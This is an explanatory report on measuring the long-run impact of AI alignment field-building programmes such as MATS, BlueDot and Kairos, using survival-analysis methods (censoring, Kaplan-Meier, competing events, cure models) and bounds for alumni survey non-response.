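# Measuring the long-run impact of alignment field-building when outcomes are delayed or not yet observed

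## What is alignment field-building, and why do its results come late?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, without harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. It ranges from mathematical theory to experiments on current models. The UK AI Security Institute argues in *The Alignment Project* that without advances in this research, people may be unable to understand or control future systems.

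Alignment field-building is spending meant to increase the number, skill or coordination of people working on alignment, rather than to fund the research itself. The Institute's Alignment Project is a research fund, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. A course that teaches a software engineer enough to apply to such a fund is field-building. Research grants sometimes build the field too, since a professor who receives one also trains students. Most published figures cover "AI safety", a wider category that includes policy work and other risks from AI, and few separate out alignment.

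The usual argument for field-building is about leverage. Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, argues that persuading an equally talented friend to do research for the rest of their career can produce far more research than spending the same time doing it yourself. She adds that this depends on how good the forgone research would have been and how hard it is to persuade people of that calibre. The benefits are hard to measure because they arrive over a whole career, while the funder has to decide about next year's grant now.

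### The kinds of programme

Introductory courses reach the most people. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, teaches free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Its *About us* page lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026.

Bootcamps are short, intensive and usually in person. ML4Good runs nine-day camps for about 20 people at a time (ML4Good, 2026). ARENA, a London bootcamp for engineers moving into alignment, lasts four to five weeks, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026).

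In a mentored research fellowship, a newcomer works on a research project under an experienced researcher. MATS, the best-known, ran a ten-week programme in autumn 2026 and offered each fellow housing, $5,000 a month, and another $8,000 a month for computing. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Other fellowships run longer from the start. Larkin lists 13 weeks for LASR Labs in London and five months for the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley. SPAR, a remote programme, is much larger. Kairos (2026), the field-building organisation that runs it, expected to accept well over 500 people in one round, from 6,000 applications.

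University groups run reading groups, talks and retreats for students. Kairos funds and advises many of them, and the number of student organisers it supports has grown from 15 a semester to over 100. These groups may matter more than one would expect from their small budgets. In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people, most of whom were already working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Of these, 25% named a university group among the four main influences on their careers, more than named any other influence.

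Career grants pay an individual to leave a job, study or look for work. BlueDot Impact offers $20,000 to $200,000 for this, and the same range in seed money for new projects. Larger funders also support new organisations, as do incubators, which give founders hands-on help as well as money. Kairos plans to open an incubator for non-technical projects in early 2027.

### Who pays, and how much

Bergal's 11-person capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025. Kairos alone raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, to cover two years. The funder's separate technical team gave $157 million for AI safety research in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). So the largest funder in the field spends about as much on building capacity as on technical research. The comparison is rough, since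 the capacity-building team also funds some work on other catastrophic risks, and its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* also covers public discussion of AI.

Estimates for the main funders appear in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. They cover all AI safety grants, field-building and research together.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
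| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |

Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information. Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. Even allowing for large errors, funding is growing several-fold in a single year.

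The number of trainees is growing too. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a career-advice organisation that does field-building itself, puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It also cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, that programmes would train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026. If both figures are about right, the 2026 fellows outnumber everyone who worked full time in the field in 2025, and most of them finished too recently for anyone to know what they went on to do.

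### From attendance to lower risk

If a training programme lowers the risk from AI, it does so in several steps. Participants learn skills that help them get a first role, they produce research in that role, and other people use the research in ways that lower the risk. Each step takes time, and the later ones are harder to see.

Attendance is easy to record, but skill takes from nine days to five months of training to develop, or well over a year for a fellow who takes a full extension. Even the mentor may be unsure at the end whether the participant has acquired it. Some of the 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that three-month projects often end too soon to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

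Getting a first role is slow for most people. The guide *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises readers to expect to spend about a year in total on study and job hunting. In an interview for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one experienced professional described going through eight hiring stages over eight months for a single post managing a small team. This is only one case, but the MATS interviews suggest a general reason for delay. Senior researchers can supervise only a limited number of juniors, so organisations wait for candidates who need little supervision. They also trust a reference from a known colleague more than credentials or even publications.

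Kairos reports much faster results. When it started in 2024, it estimated the "time-to-impact" of its best participants at one to three years; its estimate is now five to nine months. Kairos credits a stronger sense of urgency, with people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to start at once. This may well be right, but the estimate covers only the participants Kairos judged most promising (for SPAR, perhaps the top tenth), and Kairos gives no exact start or end point for the interval. Also, quick moves are the only ones anyone could have seen so far among people who took part a few months ago.

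The role itself is fairly easy to observe. Kairos had an AI agent search for its past participants' current jobs, and Kairos staff checked each match by hand. A search like this will miss people whose employers don't list their employees.

Research output comes next, though some fellows publish before they find a job. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 12 of the 87 fellows in the 9.0 cohort had a publication after about six months, compared with 26 of the 42 in the 6.0 cohort after about two years. Papers are dated and anyone can count them, but work done inside a company may never become a paper.

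Evaluators can observe only some of the ways research output is used. Citations are the common measure, but they lag behind publication. In the same MATS records, the mean is 33 citations for the 6.0 cohort and 2.2 for the later 9.0 cohort. A citation can also be a passing mention, and an AI developer can adopt a safety method without citing anyone.

Nobody can observe lower risk directly. When a catastrophe doesn't happen, there is no record of who prevented it and no way to observe what would have happened without their work. The typical delay between research and lower risk is therefore unknown, but it has a limit, because research that arrives after the decisive AI systems exist is too late.

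The whole chain can take most of a decade. Bergal describes the case of Marius Hobbhahn, who received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science and went on to a machine learning PhD. He began safety research on a grant in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. An evaluator who checked in 2020 would have found that he was still a student. Bergal chose people whose work she rates highly, so his case doesn't show what happens on average, but it does show how late a large result can become visible.

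### One fellow, six months on

A made-up example can introduce the terms statisticians use for outcomes that have not happened yet. Ana finished a three-month research fellowship six months ago and is still looking for an alignment job.

The **event** is the outcome whose timing we want to know, in this case Ana's first full-time alignment job. Her **follow-up time** is how long someone has tracked her since a stated starting point. That is six months counting from the last day of the fellowship, or nine counting from the first. Either choice is defensible, but two programmes that choose differently will report different waiting times for identical people. This is why *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a medical statistics tutorial, tells researchers to fix the event, the starting point and the unit of time before analysing anything. A **cohort** is a group of people who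 share a starting point, such as everyone who finished the fellowship with Ana.

Ana's record is subject to **right censoring**, which means that observation ends before the event, so we know only that the event had not happened by then. If *T* is the number of months from the end of the fellowship to her first job, we know that *T* is greater than 6. It could be 7 or 30, and she may never get such a job. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that the same thing happens in every cancer trial. When a trial closes, some patients have not relapsed or died, and their true time to the event is unknown. Censoring can also happen early. If Ana had stopped answering emails in month four, we would know only that *T* is greater than 4.

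Ana may still succeed, so it would be wrong to record her as a failure. In the MATS 9.0 cohort, 75 of the 87 fellows had no publication after six months, and their records are censored in the same way as hers. MATS warns that comparing raw publication rates between cohorts mixes up whether the programme helped with whether the fellows have had time to publish.

Growth makes this worse, because a programme that doubles in size every year will always have a majority of recent participants. Its raw success rate can fall even while its teaching improves. BlueDot, for example, trained most of its 10,000 people after the end of 2024, so its typical former student has had less than two years to change career. Kairos's funder has a similar problem, because the grant runs for two years and anyone who joins a Kairos programme in the second year will have at most twelve months of follow-up when the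 grant ends.

Now suppose that Ana gets a job in month eight. Her record is no longer censored and we know *T* exactly, but we still do not know the **counterfactual**, meaning what would have happened without the programme. She might have found the same job without the fellowship, found it a year later, or stayed in her old career. Waiting longer will not tell us which, though it will eventually resolve most censored records. Ana's own opinion would be some evidence. For example, Bergal quotes a grantmaker who had received both a career grant and a fellowship, and who thought that they would probably have moved into AI governance anyway, but much more slowly.

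### Reached, caused and worth

Evaluations of field-building often give one number where there are three separate questions.

Counting how many people reach the outcome is hard because records are unfinished and definitions vary. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety roles. It also puts the entire field at just over a thousand people in 2025. Both figures can be true only if most of the field has taken a BlueDot course, the field has grown a great deal since the 2025 count, or safety roles are defined differently in the two counts.

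To estimate how many people join the field because of BlueDot's courses, 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each person who joined only about 10% more likely to do so. Even then, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. If *N* people joined and the course multiplied their chance of joining by *r*, about *N*/*r* of them would have joined without it, so the course accounts for *N*(1 − 1/*r*) careers. With *N* = 1,000, this is about 91 careers if *r* = 1.1 and 500 if *r* = 2. Nobody measured the 10%, which is only an illustration, so the same headcount is compatible with very different effects. Better follow-up of participants cannot establish *r*, because it depends on what similar people do without the course.

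A headcount doesn't measure how much each outcome is worth, because it gives a junior hire the same weight as the founder of a research organisation. Kairos assumes that returns to talent are heavy-tailed, with a few people accounting for much of the total. If so, the average participant is a poor guide to a programme's value. The value can also be negative. 80,000 Hours accepts that field-building can draw people away from better work, and notes that some critics think the whole field has done harm, for example by speeding up AI progress.

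Worth also takes the longest of the three to observe. In 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and the organisation had no permanent full-time staff. By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 people. The funder could hardly have predicted this growth from those five fellows, and it says that its early grants felt "highly speculative at the time". Coefficient Giving chose MATS as an example because the grant had succeeded. A fair estimate of what such grants are worth would also need to include the equally speculative ones that failed.

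## How can people whose outcome is still pending be counted?

A funder who wants to know how many fellows go on to alignment jobs usually gets a list on which some fellows have jobs and others are still looking. Survival analysis, also called event-history analysis, uses both kinds of record. Its terms come from studies of deaths and equipment failures, so a fellow who "survives" here is one who still has no alignment job.

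### Survival, hazard and cumulative incidence

With *T* again standing for the months until a first alignment job, the **survival function** gives the share of the cohort still without a job after *t* months:

*S*(*t*) = Pr(*T* > *t*)

*S*(*t*), the share of fellows who have not gotten the job by month *t*, starts at 1 and can only fall. The **cumulative incidence** is the share who have gotten the job by month *t*. It equals 1 − *S*(*t*) as long as getting the job is the only event that can end a fellow's wait.

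The **hazard** is the rate at which jobs arrive at time *t* among the people who don't yet have one:

*h*(*t*) = lim (Δ→0) Pr(*t* ≤ *T* < *t* + Δ | *T* ≥ *t*) / Δ

With monthly data, the hazard is roughly the fraction of people still looking at the start of a month who get a job during it. If 40 fellows are still looking at the start of month nine and two of them get jobs that month, the hazard is 5% a month, however many fellows got jobs earlier. The survival function can be calculated from the hazard at every moment, because *S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*). If the hazard stays at 5% a month, 46% of fellows get a job within one year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 71% within two.

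The hazard is useful because unfinished records still help to estimate it. Ana has searched for six months, and we don't yet know what will happen in her seventh. But she could have got a job in each of those six months and didn't, so she belongs in the denominator for each of them.

### Ten fellows, by hand

*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) gave the standard way to estimate *S*(*t*) from such records.

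Their method multiplies conditional probabilities. To go twelve months without a job, a fellow has to go six months without one and then another six, so

Pr(*T* > 12) = Pr(*T* > 6) × Pr(*T* > 12 | *T* > 6)

The two factors don't have to come from the same people. Anyone with at least six months of follow-up can help with the first, even if we know nothing about their second six months. Kaplan and Meier cut time finely enough that each interval contains only one date on which jobs start. Intervals with no jobs contribute a factor of 1 and drop out. For the rest, let *d*ⱼ be the number of fellows who get jobs at time *t*ⱼ, and *n*ⱼ the number **at risk**, meaning still looking and still under observation just before *t*ⱼ. The estimate is the product

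*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ), taken over every *t*ⱼ up to *t*

In an invented example, five of ten fellows get jobs, at months 3, 6, 6, 12 and 20. The other five have no job when last contacted, at months 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24. Jobs and last contacts coincide at months 6 and 12. Kaplan and Meier's convention puts the jobs first, so the fellow last contacted at month 6 still counts as at risk when the two month-6 jobs start.

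| Month | At risk | Jobs | Factor | *S* | Last contacts before the next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 | none |
| 6 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.70 | months 6 and 9 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.56 | months 12 and 18 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.28 | month 24 (no later job) |

An estimated 72% of fellows have a job by month 24. Counting the pending people as failures would lower the estimate to 50%. Dropping them would raise it to 100%, as it would for any programme that had placed at least one person, because only the successes would be left.

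A second method gives the same answer and shows what happens to the missing information. Each fellow starts with a weight of one tenth. Whenever someone's follow-up ends without a job, their weight is shared equally among the people still at risk. By month 20, the two remaining fellows each have a weight of 0.28, so the single job that month counts for nearly three people.

This makes the last step very fragile. If that fellow had still been looking at month 24, the estimate would have been 44% instead of 72%. If the other remaining fellow's last contact had been at month 19 instead of 24, only one person would have been at risk at month 20, and the estimate would have been 100%. Kaplan and Meier give an approximate variance:

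Var[*S*(*t*)] ≈ *S*(*t*)² × Σ *d*ⱼ / [*n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ)]

For the ten fellows, the standard error is 17 percentage points at month 12 and 22 at month 24. The usual 95% interval at month 24 runs from about 30% to an impossible value above 100%, a sign that the approximation no longer works. A published curve should therefore include the number of people at risk at each date. Beyond month 24, the data show only that *S* is between 0 and 0.28.

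Kaplan and Meier's opening example resembles a programme that has grown tenfold. A laboratory starts testing 100 items in 1955 and 1,000 more in 1956. Of the first batch, 30 survive one year and 15 survive two. Of the second batch, 250 survive one year, and then the study ends. The first batch alone gives a two-year survival of 15%. The product method multiplies the first-year survival rate of all 1,100 items (280/1,100 = 0.255) by the second-year rate from the first batch (15/30 = 0.5), which gives 12.7%. Leaving out the 250 items still working when the study ends would give 15/850, or under 2%.

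The large new batch provides no data on the second year. For a training programme, the late part of the curve likewise comes from a few early participants who entered a different job market. If jobs have since become much easier or harder to find, the curve will be inaccurate for current fellows. Kaplan and Meier suggest estimating separate curves for groups with different lengths of follow-up and comparing them over the period they share.

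### Alumni who stop replying

The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to a person's job prospects. If a fellow's follow-up ends at month nine, the method uses the people still under observation to estimate her later outcomes, so her chance of getting a job from then on must be the same as theirs. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, calls a version of this a "rather strong assumption" and notes that it can be tested only with additional information.

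Whether people no longer being followed can be assumed to have the same prospects as those who still are depends on why their follow-up ended. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007) say in *Tutorial in biostatistics* that this assumption is usually safe if the evaluator collected the data on a fixed day and some fellows had finished more recently than others. They are more cautious about people who drop out. In a medical study, healthy participants may see no reason to keep coming, and the sicker ones who remain then make the disease look more common than it is.

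Alumni surveys have a similar problem. A fellow who has sent forty applications without success may not want to fill in a form about their career. Suppose the four fellows last contacted at months 6, 9, 12 and 18 all stopped replying for this reason, and none of them had a job by month 24. Then the true figure is 50%, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 72% is 22 percentage points too high. If all four instead stopped replying because they had just started jobs and were busy, the true figure is 90%, and the estimate is too low.

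The evaluator can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right. Kaplan and Meier point out that such data always fit a model in which events and losses are independent, and also many models in which they are not. The evaluator therefore needs other information, which might come from a mentor, public employment records, or a determined effort to trace a random sample of the silent alumni.

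Searching for people online, as Kairos did, helps only if the evaluator treats finding a job and finding none in the same way. A fellow with a page on an employer's website is easier to find than one who is still looking for a job. If the evaluator adds the jobs that turn up but leaves everyone else's record ending at their last reply, the search will push the estimate up. The simple range from 50% to 90% is worth reporting whenever many people have stopped replying, because it needs no assumption about them.

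### Comparing two programmes

Suppose a funder wants to know whether programme A places its fellows faster than programme B. The **log-rank test** compares the jobs A's fellows got with the jobs they would have got if the programmes were equally good. Say that at month six, nine fellows from A and eleven from B are still looking, and four of the twenty get jobs. If the programmes don't differ, A's expected share is 4 × 9/20 = 1.8 jobs. The analyst repeats this for every month in which somebody got a job, adds up A's observed jobs (*O*) and expected jobs (*E*), and calculates

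*Z* = (*O* − *E*) / √*V*

Here *V* is the sum of the monthly variances, each equal to *d*(*n* − *d*)/(*n* − 1) × *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is A's share of the people at risk. The variance for month six is 0.83. If the programmes are equally good and the samples are reasonably large, *Z* falls outside the range from −2 to 2 about one time in twenty. Cox connects the test to work by Nathan Mantel in 1966 and by Richard and Julian Peto in 1972. The test indicates whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, but doesn't estimate its size.

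Cox's own model does estimate a size, and it can take account of other characteristics such as prior research experience. It assumes that a person with characteristics *z* has the hazard

*h*(*t* | *z*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βz*)

where *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard that can have any shape. If *z* is 1 for fellows from A and 0 for fellows from B, then exp(*β*) is the **hazard ratio** between them, and the model assumes it is the same at every *t*.

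We can estimate *β* without knowing the baseline hazard. Each time somebody gets a job, Cox's method uses the probability that it would be this person rather than one of the others still looking. Suppose one fellow from A and two from B are still looking. With a hazard ratio of 2, the next job goes to the fellow from A with probability 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 1/2. With a ratio of 1, the probability is 1/3. The baseline hazard multiplies every term in the fraction, so it cancels. The estimate of *β* is the value that makes the order in which people actually got jobs most probable.

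A hazard ratio of 2 means that at any moment, fellows from A who are still looking get jobs at twice the rate of fellows from B who are still looking. This is easy to misread as "twice as many get jobs". Under Cox's model, *S* for programme A is the square of *S* for programme B. So if 50% of B's fellows have a job by month 24, 75% of A's do. If 90% of B's do, 99% of A's do.

Hazard ratios can also mislead because the hazard at month seven describes only the people still waiting then, and the two groups may by that point contain different sorts of people. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) illustrates this with two hypothetical cancer trials. The same can happen with a course for job candidates. Suppose half of all candidates are strong, with a 20% chance of a job each month, and half are weak, with a 2% chance. The course doubles everyone's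 chances, to 40% and 4%. In the first month the hazard ratio for the whole group is 2. By the seventh it is 0.99, because the course has already placed 95% of its strong candidates, while a quarter of the strong candidates who didn't take it are still looking and keep getting hired. Someone who saw only the latest ratio would think the course had stopped working, even though after six months 59% of those who took it have jobs, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

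Statisticians disagree about how much this matters in practice. Miguel Hernán made the criticism influential in 2010, and *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (2025) re-examines his argument. Dumas and Stensrud prefer to compare survival curves directly, which avoids the problem.

One good way to compare curves is the **restricted mean**, the average time without the event up to a fixed date *t*\*. It equals the area under the survival curve from 0 to *t*\*. For the ten fellows and a date of 24 months, the area is

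(1 × 3) + (0.90 × 3) + (0.70 × 6) + (0.56 × 8) + (0.28 × 4) = 15.5 months

The average fellow spends 15.5 of the first 24 months without an alignment job and 8.5 months in the field, if nobody who gets a job leaves it. The difference between two programmes' averages is the area between their curves. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend this measure for clinical trials because it is easy to interpret and valid whether or not the hazard ratio is constant.

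I think the case is stronger still for field-building, where a funder is paying for time spent on the problem.

Suppose two programmes each place 60% of their fellows within two years, one at month 6 and the other at month 18. A headcount at month 24 shows no difference. The restricted means show that the first programme yields 7.2 more months of work per participant (0.6 × 12), and a funder can compare that gain with the programme's cost.

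The evaluator should choose a *t*\* that the data can support, and do so before seeing the results. Only two of the ten fellows are still at risk after month 18, so month 12 would be a safer choice. The average time in the field up to month 12 is 2.1 months.

### Settling in another career

Some fellows stop looking for an alignment job and go back to software engineering for good or train as doctors, a possibility this section has so far left out. Each of these is a **competing event**, which prevents the event of interest or at least prevents it from happening first. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that the event of interest can still happen after censoring but never after a competing event.

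Treating people who have settled into other work as censored makes the estimate of eventual entry too high. The Kaplan-Meier method would count them as if they were as likely to get an alignment job as the fellows still looking, even though they are less likely to get one.

The correct calculation keeps track of the share of people who have had neither event. For each month with an alignment job, the analyst multiplies this share, as it stood just before, by the fraction of people at risk who got one, and then adds up the results:

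*I*(*t*) = Σ *S*(*t*ⱼ₋₁) × *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ

Here *d*ⱼ counts only alignment jobs, while *S* falls whenever someone either gets an alignment job or settles in another career. Suppose the fellows last contacted at months 9 and 12 had settled in other careers at those dates. The jobs at months 3 and 6 contribute 0.10 and 0.20 as before, leaving 0.70 still looking. At month 9, one of the six people at risk settles elsewhere, and the share still looking falls to 0.583. At month 12, one of the five people at risk gets an alignment job, which adds 0.117, and another settles elsewhere, leaving 0.35 still looking. The job at month 20 adds half of the remaining 0.35, or 0.175. By month 24, 59% have entered the field, rather than 72%, another 23% have settled elsewhere, and about 18% are still looking.

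The error can be large in real data. Putter and colleagues followed 329 men with HIV and estimated the share who would develop AIDS first and the share who would first develop a more aggressive form of the virus. When they treated each event as censoring for the other, the 13-year estimates were 57% and 50%, which add up to an impossible 107%. The correct figures were 41% and 38%.

Competing events also matter when judging a grant's effect. Suppose fellows have a 4% chance each month of getting an alignment job and a 6% chance of giving up and settling elsewhere. If these rates stay constant, 40% eventually enter the field (4/10). Now suppose a career grant covers their rent, which lowers the monthly chance of giving up to 2%. Two thirds then eventually enter the field (4/6), even though the monthly chance of getting an alignment job is still 4%. A Cox model of that rate alone would give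 a hazard ratio of 1, which would not reflect any of this increase.

### Never, or not yet?

Some fellows will never take an alignment job, however long anyone waits. **Cure models**, which date from the 1940s and owe their name to medicine, include such people explicitly. If π is the share who will never have the event and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the survival function for everyone else, then

*S*(*t*) = π + (1 − π) × *S*ᵤ(*t*)

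The curve falls, then levels off at π. This model is attractive for a training programme because π is close to what a funder wants to know. But the data can identify π only if follow-up lasts longer than the slowest eventual entrant takes to enter. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that otherwise the data cannot distinguish people who will enter later from those who never will.

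Two invented cohorts show how bad this can be:

| Share with an alignment job by | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can enter, at 3% a month | 9% | 17% | 84% |
| Half never enter, the rest enter at 6.5% a month | 9% | 17% | 49% |

In a cohort of 87, the size of MATS 9.0, the two programmes differ by about a third of a person at month 3. No statistical technique could tell them apart after six months, even though one will end up with far more people in the field.

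Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a rule under which follow-up is long enough when the share of eventual entrants who have not yet entered is less than 5% of the share of the whole cohort who have not yet entered. In the cohort where half never enter, that takes about 55 months. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) warns that stopping early tends to make the "never" group look too large, because people who are merely slow to enter get counted in it.

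Analysts often take a flat stretch at the end of the survival curve as evidence that follow-up was long enough. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) cautions that this visual check is often ambiguous. Formal tests can fail too. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 people who would all eventually have the event, but whose hazard rose and fell in waves. When follow-up ended during a lull, the curve flattened with over half the people still waiting, and standard tests indicated both a "cured" group and sufficient follow-up. Extending follow-up to the next lull produced another convincing plateau, with about 25% still waiting.

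Alignment hiring could easily produce such lulls. Fellowships and PhD programmes often admit people once a year, and a programme that surveys its alumni annually will record no new jobs between surveys. A flat curve from March to August may therefore reflect only the timing of admissions or surveys.

Putter and Andersen advise modelling what happens to people instead of estimating who will never have the event. In their data on 1,406 leukaemia patients, a cure model suggested that older patients were, if anything, more likely to be cured of relapse. A better explanation, from a competing-events analysis, was that more of the older patients died before they could relapse. A programme can follow the same advice by recording when its alumni settle into other careers. This seems more useful than estimating how many alumni will never have the outcome, because that estimate depends on events nobody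 has yet observed.

### Leaving and coming back

People may also leave the field after a first job and later return. Someone might do alignment research on a six-month grant, take a job at a bank when the money runs out, and return two years later. An analysis that stops at the first job counts this person as a permanent success, while one that treats the bank job as a competing event would not count the return.

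**Multi-state models** handle this by giving each situation its own state and each possible move between states its own hazard. The simplest version has two states, in the field and out of it. Suppose people outside have a 5% chance of entering each month, and people inside have a 2% chance of leaving. After 24 months, 71% of a cohort have had an alignment job at some point, but only 59% are in one. The share who have ever had one eventually approaches 100%, while the share currently in one levels off at 71% (5/7). The gap between how many alumni have worked in alignment and how many work in it now therefore grows as a programme ages.

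The calculation assumes that a person's chance of moving depends only on their present state, which statisticians call the **Markov property**. This assumption is doubtful here, because someone who has already worked in the field has contacts and a track record, and can probably return more easily than a newcomer can enter. For similar problems in cancer studies, Putter and colleagues describe splitting a state according to what came before it. An evaluator could separate "has never worked in the field" from "has left the field" and estimate a different rate of entry for each.

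The evaluator also has to decide whether to measure time from the end of the fellowship or restart it whenever a person changes state. Restarting it suits departures better if people tend to leave when a twelve-month contract ends, because their chance of leaving then depends on how long they have been in the post. Either way, the evaluator needs the start and end dates of every job. A list of where alumni work today isn't enough to estimate the rates, because it doesn't distinguish people who never left from people who left and returned.

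## What do published alumni figures show?

Few alignment programmes publish dated job histories. Most publish a single percentage, the share of former participants working in AI safety when someone checked, and these percentages range from 36% to 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how evaluators define working in the field, whether they ask alumni or look them up, how they treat people they can't find, and how long after the programme they check.

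### What counts as working in the field

The most detailed survey is from 2024, when MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes about their careers. These programmes ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, which was 46% of the alumni and implies a total of about 157. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment research.

That 78% combines the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. The independent researchers could include both someone with a year's funding and someone working unpaid between job applications. If the event is a full-time alignment job, as it was for Ana, at most 49% of respondents had one when they replied.

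The definition mattered even more for the fellows who stayed on for MATS's spring 2024 extension. MATS reported that 61% of these 36 fellows were working full time on AI safety within five months. But only 6%, or two people, were at technical safety organisations, while another 33% were independent researchers and 22% were doing PhDs. A further 17% had not found employment by December 2024. The 61% is useful to a funder who wants more people doing research of any kind, but the 6% is a better measure of whether organisations are hiring MATS fellows.

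The meaning of "published" varies just as much. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, but the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment work first appears. In the extension, 75% of fellows had published a paper, a forum post or some code, and conferences had accepted 57% of that work. A programme can therefore accurately report a high or low publication rate for the same people, depending on what it counts.

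Participants in the survey also had very different amounts of time to find a role, from over two years for the earliest to less than a year for the latest. Without the date each person started work, nobody can calculate what share were in the field after twelve months.

### People who never replied

More than half of the MATS alumni didn't answer the 2024 survey. The two extreme assumptions about them again give a range. If a fraction *r* of alumni reply and a fraction *p* of those are in the field, then

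*rp* ≤ true share ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*)

Of the 72 MATS alumni who responded, 56 were doing alignment research. If none of the about 85 non-respondents were, the true share is 56/157, or 36%. If all of them were, it is 141/157, or 90%. The same calculation puts the share with an alignment job or internship between 22% and 76%.

These ranges are wide because their width is always 1 − *r*, whatever the respondents say. A narrower estimate requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply. If they were half as likely as the respondents to be doing alignment research, for example, the overall share would be 57%. This seems more plausible than either extreme, but no data supports the choice of one half.

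Only one of the 72 respondents was working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni of the same programmes said they were, but they first answered in September 2024, too late for the main figures. Survey researchers sometimes treat late repliers as a rough guide to people who never reply, so these two answers are weak evidence about the alumni who didn't respond. But MATS points out that several other alumni also answered late, so adding only these two would exaggerate the share in capabilities work.

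MATS ran a newer survey in the third quarter of 2025. The results appear on a website about MATS's selection process (MATS, 2026), which is dated 10 May 2026 and names no author or publisher. Someone at MATS or working for it almost certainly produced the analysis, because it uses application scores, mentor evaluations and alumni records that only MATS would hold, and includes recommendations for MATS's next intake. Mentions of "project memory" suggest that an AI agent did part of the work.

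The newer survey had 123 respondents, but MATS gives no response rate. If MATS sent the survey to nearly all of the 446 people it had trained by early 2026, about 28% replied, and the extreme assumptions would give results about 72 percentage points apart.

A more basic problem is that the survey's written summary and its table also disagree. The summary says that between 50% and more than 80% of respondents work at an AI safety organisation, depending on the cohort, but the table above it gives 83% to 100%. The same table puts between 50% and 100% of each cohort at a frontier AI lab, which is hard to reconcile with nearly everyone being at a safety organisation unless the two categories overlap almost completely. The most likely explanation is a mistake in sorting the answers, and neither set of figures is much use until someone corrects it. MATS treats the survey results as an upper bound,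 because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond.

MATS uses a figure of 80% in its recruitment advertisements. The advertisement for its summer 2026 programme applied the figure to all alumni, but by mid-2026 MATS applied it only to those who graduated before 2025. The newer wording is better because everyone it covers has had well over a year to find a role. But a reader who remembers the old wording could easily miss that the claim has narrowed, and neither advertisement explains how MATS arrived at the figure.

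In a dataset of 647 LinkedIn profiles compiled in 2025, about 80% of people were still working in AI safety. The profiles came from alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. The dataset only includes people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and its compiler estimated that these were between a third and a half of all alumni. Someone who has gone back to software engineering may well leave a safety fellowship off their profile. If the dataset covers a third of alumni, the share of all alumni still working in AI safety could be anywhere from 27% to 93%, and if it covers half, from 40% to 90%. The compiler also classified people quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and described the 80% as only a rough indication.

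The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence because both could be too high for the same reason. The profiles also show that 11% of fellows went on to a second fellowship, which a single percentage hides. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20% did. Someone in a second fellowship is in one sense working in AI safety, but hasn't yet found a job in it.

### Looking everybody up

An evaluator can avoid much of the non-response problem by looking up every participant from a complete list. BlueDot did this in early 2024 for its 2022 alignment course, using LinkedIn, personal websites, blog posts and a survey. It had offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, and judged from their application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked in AI safety. By early 2024, 123 of the 342 (36%) were working roughly full time in the field.

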